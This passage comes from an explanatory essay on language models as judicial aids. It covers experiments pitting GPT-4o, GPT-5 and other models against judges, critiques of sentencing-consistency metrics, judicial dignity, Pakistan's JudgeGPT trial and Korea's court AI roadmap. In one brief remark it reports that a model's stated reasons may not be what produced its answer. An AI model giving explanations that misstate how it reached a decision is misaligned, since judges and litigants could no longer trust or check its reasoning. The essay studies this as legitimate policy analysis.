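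Fine interprets the result through social identity theory, which holds that people evaluate new things partly by what they mean for the groups they belong to. A judge who sees judging as skilled work may welcome a tool that improves her work and be indifferent to one that speeds up the court. But the messages also described different benefits, and a judge could reasonably consider better judging more useful than faster judging without feeling that her identity was at stake. A sharper test would be whether the role message had its largest effect on the judges who identified most strongly with the profession.

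Prior experience with AI predicted the judges' answers better than anything else. That experience was not randomly assigned, so it may have made judges more favourable, or judges who were already favourable may have been more likely to try AI. In the federal survey, judges who used AI at home were also more likely to use it at work, and this link is ambiguous in the same way. Fine's experiment measured judges' intentions after they read a message, not their later behaviour.

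The judges trusted AI more for research and education than for sentencing, bail or parole. Some told Fine they feared that AI would erode judicial discretion, a concern that hardly came up in the federal survey. Fine's questions covered decisions about punishment and release, so the judges had more reason to think about discretion.

### Models and judges on the same case

The German judges' last question, about machines that decide better, makes sense only if someone can tell which of two decisions is better. This is easiest when the law provides an answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war crimes appeal from Spamann and Klöhn's experiment on 31 federal judges. The precedent and the defendant's likeability varied between versions of the case.

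In the version of the experiment where a sympathetic defendant faced a precedent that supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Law students in the same experiment behaved much more like the model than like the judges. Each version had only about eight judges, and the model worked from summaries of the longest documents because it could not process the full text.

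In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then repeated a more ordinary experiment with GPT-5. A woman had been severely injured in a car her friend was driving. Under Kansas law she could receive at most $250,000 for pain and similar losses, while under Nebraska law she would get the full $750,000. Some participants applied Wyoming's firm rule, which required them to use the law of the place where the accident happened. The rest applied South Dakota's looser standard, which pointed to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took that to be the state where both friends lived.

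The 61 federal judges reached the designers' answer 52 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. Some older models that did not work through problems step by step did slightly worse than the judges. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

The judges' answers had a pattern, even though their score of 52 per cent was close to chance. They applied the Kansas limit in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent. Many seem to have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her compensation. They also avoided the limit more often under the South Dakota standard than under the Wyoming rule, though the sample is too small to be sure of the difference. A standard gives judges room to decide what matters most, so some of the "errors" may have been lawful uses of discretion. Posner and Saran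 doubt that South Dakota law required the answer the designers counted as correct.

That defence does not work for Wyoming. Only a third of the judges applied the limit when the rule required it and the injured woman was the more sympathetic party. The rest may have been fair, but they did not follow the law. The driver had to pay much of the difference himself, and a model that follows a clear rule every time would have treated him more lawfully.

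In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested how people and language models handle conflicts between law and justice. Their six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the two considerations, while the models mostly ignored one when told to follow the other.

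Whoever writes the instructions therefore has a great deal of power. If a court adopted such a model, a technician who replaced "apply the law" with "reach a just result" could change the outcome of many cases without any judge deciding to do so. The technician's discretion would be even harder to see than a pretrial officer's choices on a risk form.

Discussing his results in an April 2026 lecture, Posner compared the models to law students, who also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* For close calls, he said he would rather have a human "flip the coin", so that people could argue about the result. Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI behind the scenes, without always admitting it.

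Judge Kevin Newsom of a federal appeals court disclosed in an opinion that he had asked a model whether putting in an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. Advocates of this method think it gives judges evidence of what words ordinarily mean and leaves less to their own preferences. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise. A judge still has to choose the model and word the question, and can ask again if they dislike the answer. At a panel discussion with Newsom, covered in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, the speakers agreed that judges should not surrender the decision itself.

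### Why less variation does not mean better sentences

Sentencing is a harder test for a model because the law usually permits many answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), from the University of Haifa, compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. It tests prompts with and without examples, and prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

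The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they treat the judges' average as a minimum standard and argue that a model that beats the judges by this standard is closer to any plausible right answer. That does not follow. Suppose five judges sentence an offender to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, an average of 6, and a model gives 7 years every time.

| If the right sentence is | Judges' average error | Model's error |
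|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 2.4 years | 1 year |
| 4 years | 2.8 years | 3 years |

If the judges' average is right, the model is much more accurate than the judges. If the second judge is right, the model is less accurate than they are, and because it is perfectly consistent, every offender in this position serves three years too many. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so the average is a better guess than the view of one judge picked at random, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges share, such as the leniency in incest cases that an Australian appeal court thought had become normal.

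Sentences also have to reflect the facts of each case, not just vary little. A program that answered "five years" to every rape would be perfectly consistent but would sentence very badly. The models do distinguish between cases. Another Haifa paper, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), reports that models' proposed sentences correlated strongly with those courts had imposed and were about as severe. However, a model's training data may have included published cases and their outcomes, which complicates tests on real cases. Posner and Saran gave this as one reason to prefer controlled experiments.

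The variation among the 123 judges was between different people, whereas repeated answers from one model are more like one judge sentencing the same man again and again. A Slovenian judge who starts every robbery sentence at about four years would also look very consistent in such a test.

If every court used the same model and followed its answer, differences in sentencing between judges would disappear. An offender could no longer complain that another judge would have spared him prison. That would be fairer, even if the sentences were no wiser. But any mistake in the model would affect every defendant at once, and no court would give a different sentence that might lead people to suspect the mistake.

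### The judge's dignity

Tamez and Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, give judges a reason to keep more of their work than the final decision. Their argument concerns the dignity that comes with a judge's role. This dignity depends on public respect, and judges can lose it by doing the job badly or by no longer doing the parts of it that people respect. Tamez and Symons set aside the dignity that every human being has, because no technology can remove it.

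Tamez and Symons argue that people defer to judges largely because judges weigh the arguments and explain the result. If a model does the interpreting, the judge supervises its output and may gradually lose the ability to do it herself. If nobody can say how the model reached its recommendation, she can't properly explain a decision that rests on it. The losing side then has less reason to accept the judgment, and the court loses authority. Tamez and Symons grant that AI could make judges faster, more consistent and less biased. They want systems that provide explanations for their output, training for judges, and a person who remains responsible for the reasons.

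They also concede that it can be good for a social role to lose dignity, which limits the argument a good deal. If AI gave defendants fairer and quicker decisions, judges' loss of dignity would be a poor objection to using it. The loss matters only if it also damages public trust in the courts or the quality of the courts' reasoning, both of which researchers can measure.

One reply is that judges' reasons were never quite what the argument assumes. The judges in the war crimes experiment, for example, never mentioned the sympathy that had swayed them. Judges also have assistants, and the public receives a judge's promise to stand behind the reasons, whoever wrote the first draft. A judge can make that promise honestly if she checks a model's draft line by line. Research on human oversight gives grounds to doubt that she will, and a fluent draft makes it easy to stop checking too soon. Posner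 adds that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

A second reply comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first got the assistant and training in using it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

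Judges who took the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those who took the general course. Districts where more judges had received both the assistant and the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly, and the measured quality of judges' writing rose slightly. The training also led judges to use the assistant less for open-ended legal questions, where errors are hard to spot, and more for improving and summarising text.

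People who have waited years for a judgment are probably treated with more dignity by a court that decides their cases than by one that leaves them pending. The trial also suggests that training can steer judges towards uses that leave the reasoning to them. But Mehmood and colleagues were evaluating a tool they had helped to build, and a low appeal rate is weak evidence of good decisions. The follow-up survey took place after about three months, so it could not show whether judges will reason less well after ten years of help. That slow loss of skill is the most plausible of Tamez and Symons's fears, and whether it will happen remains an open question.

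### South Korea's roadmap

In most of these examples, judges kept language models out of decisions about punishment. But South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025 whose tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending, according to *Governing adjudication with AI* (Choi and Oh, 2026). The first task could produce something like a sentencing database or guideline, and the second something like a risk tool, though either might use newer technology.

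Korean researchers are poorly prepared to help. Choi and Oh reviewed Korean work on predicting court decisions and found that lawyers and engineers had worked almost entirely separately. No study had both a lawyer and an engineer as authors, and none of the legal studies evaluated a Korean model. Choi and Oh want the two groups to design systems together around the principle that punishment must match blame, the duty to give reasons, and judicial independence. They also want courts to start with simpler models whose workings a lawyer can follow.

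They would separate three predictions that researchers can easily conflate: whether the defendant is guilty, which legal provision applies, and what the sentence should be. Suppose a man took a shop's cash after pushing the owner aside. A prediction of "two years" from the bare facts rests on unstated assumptions that he did it and that the push made it robbery rather than theft. If the judge settles both questions first, the model predicts only the sentence, and she can see which part of the decision it is helping with.
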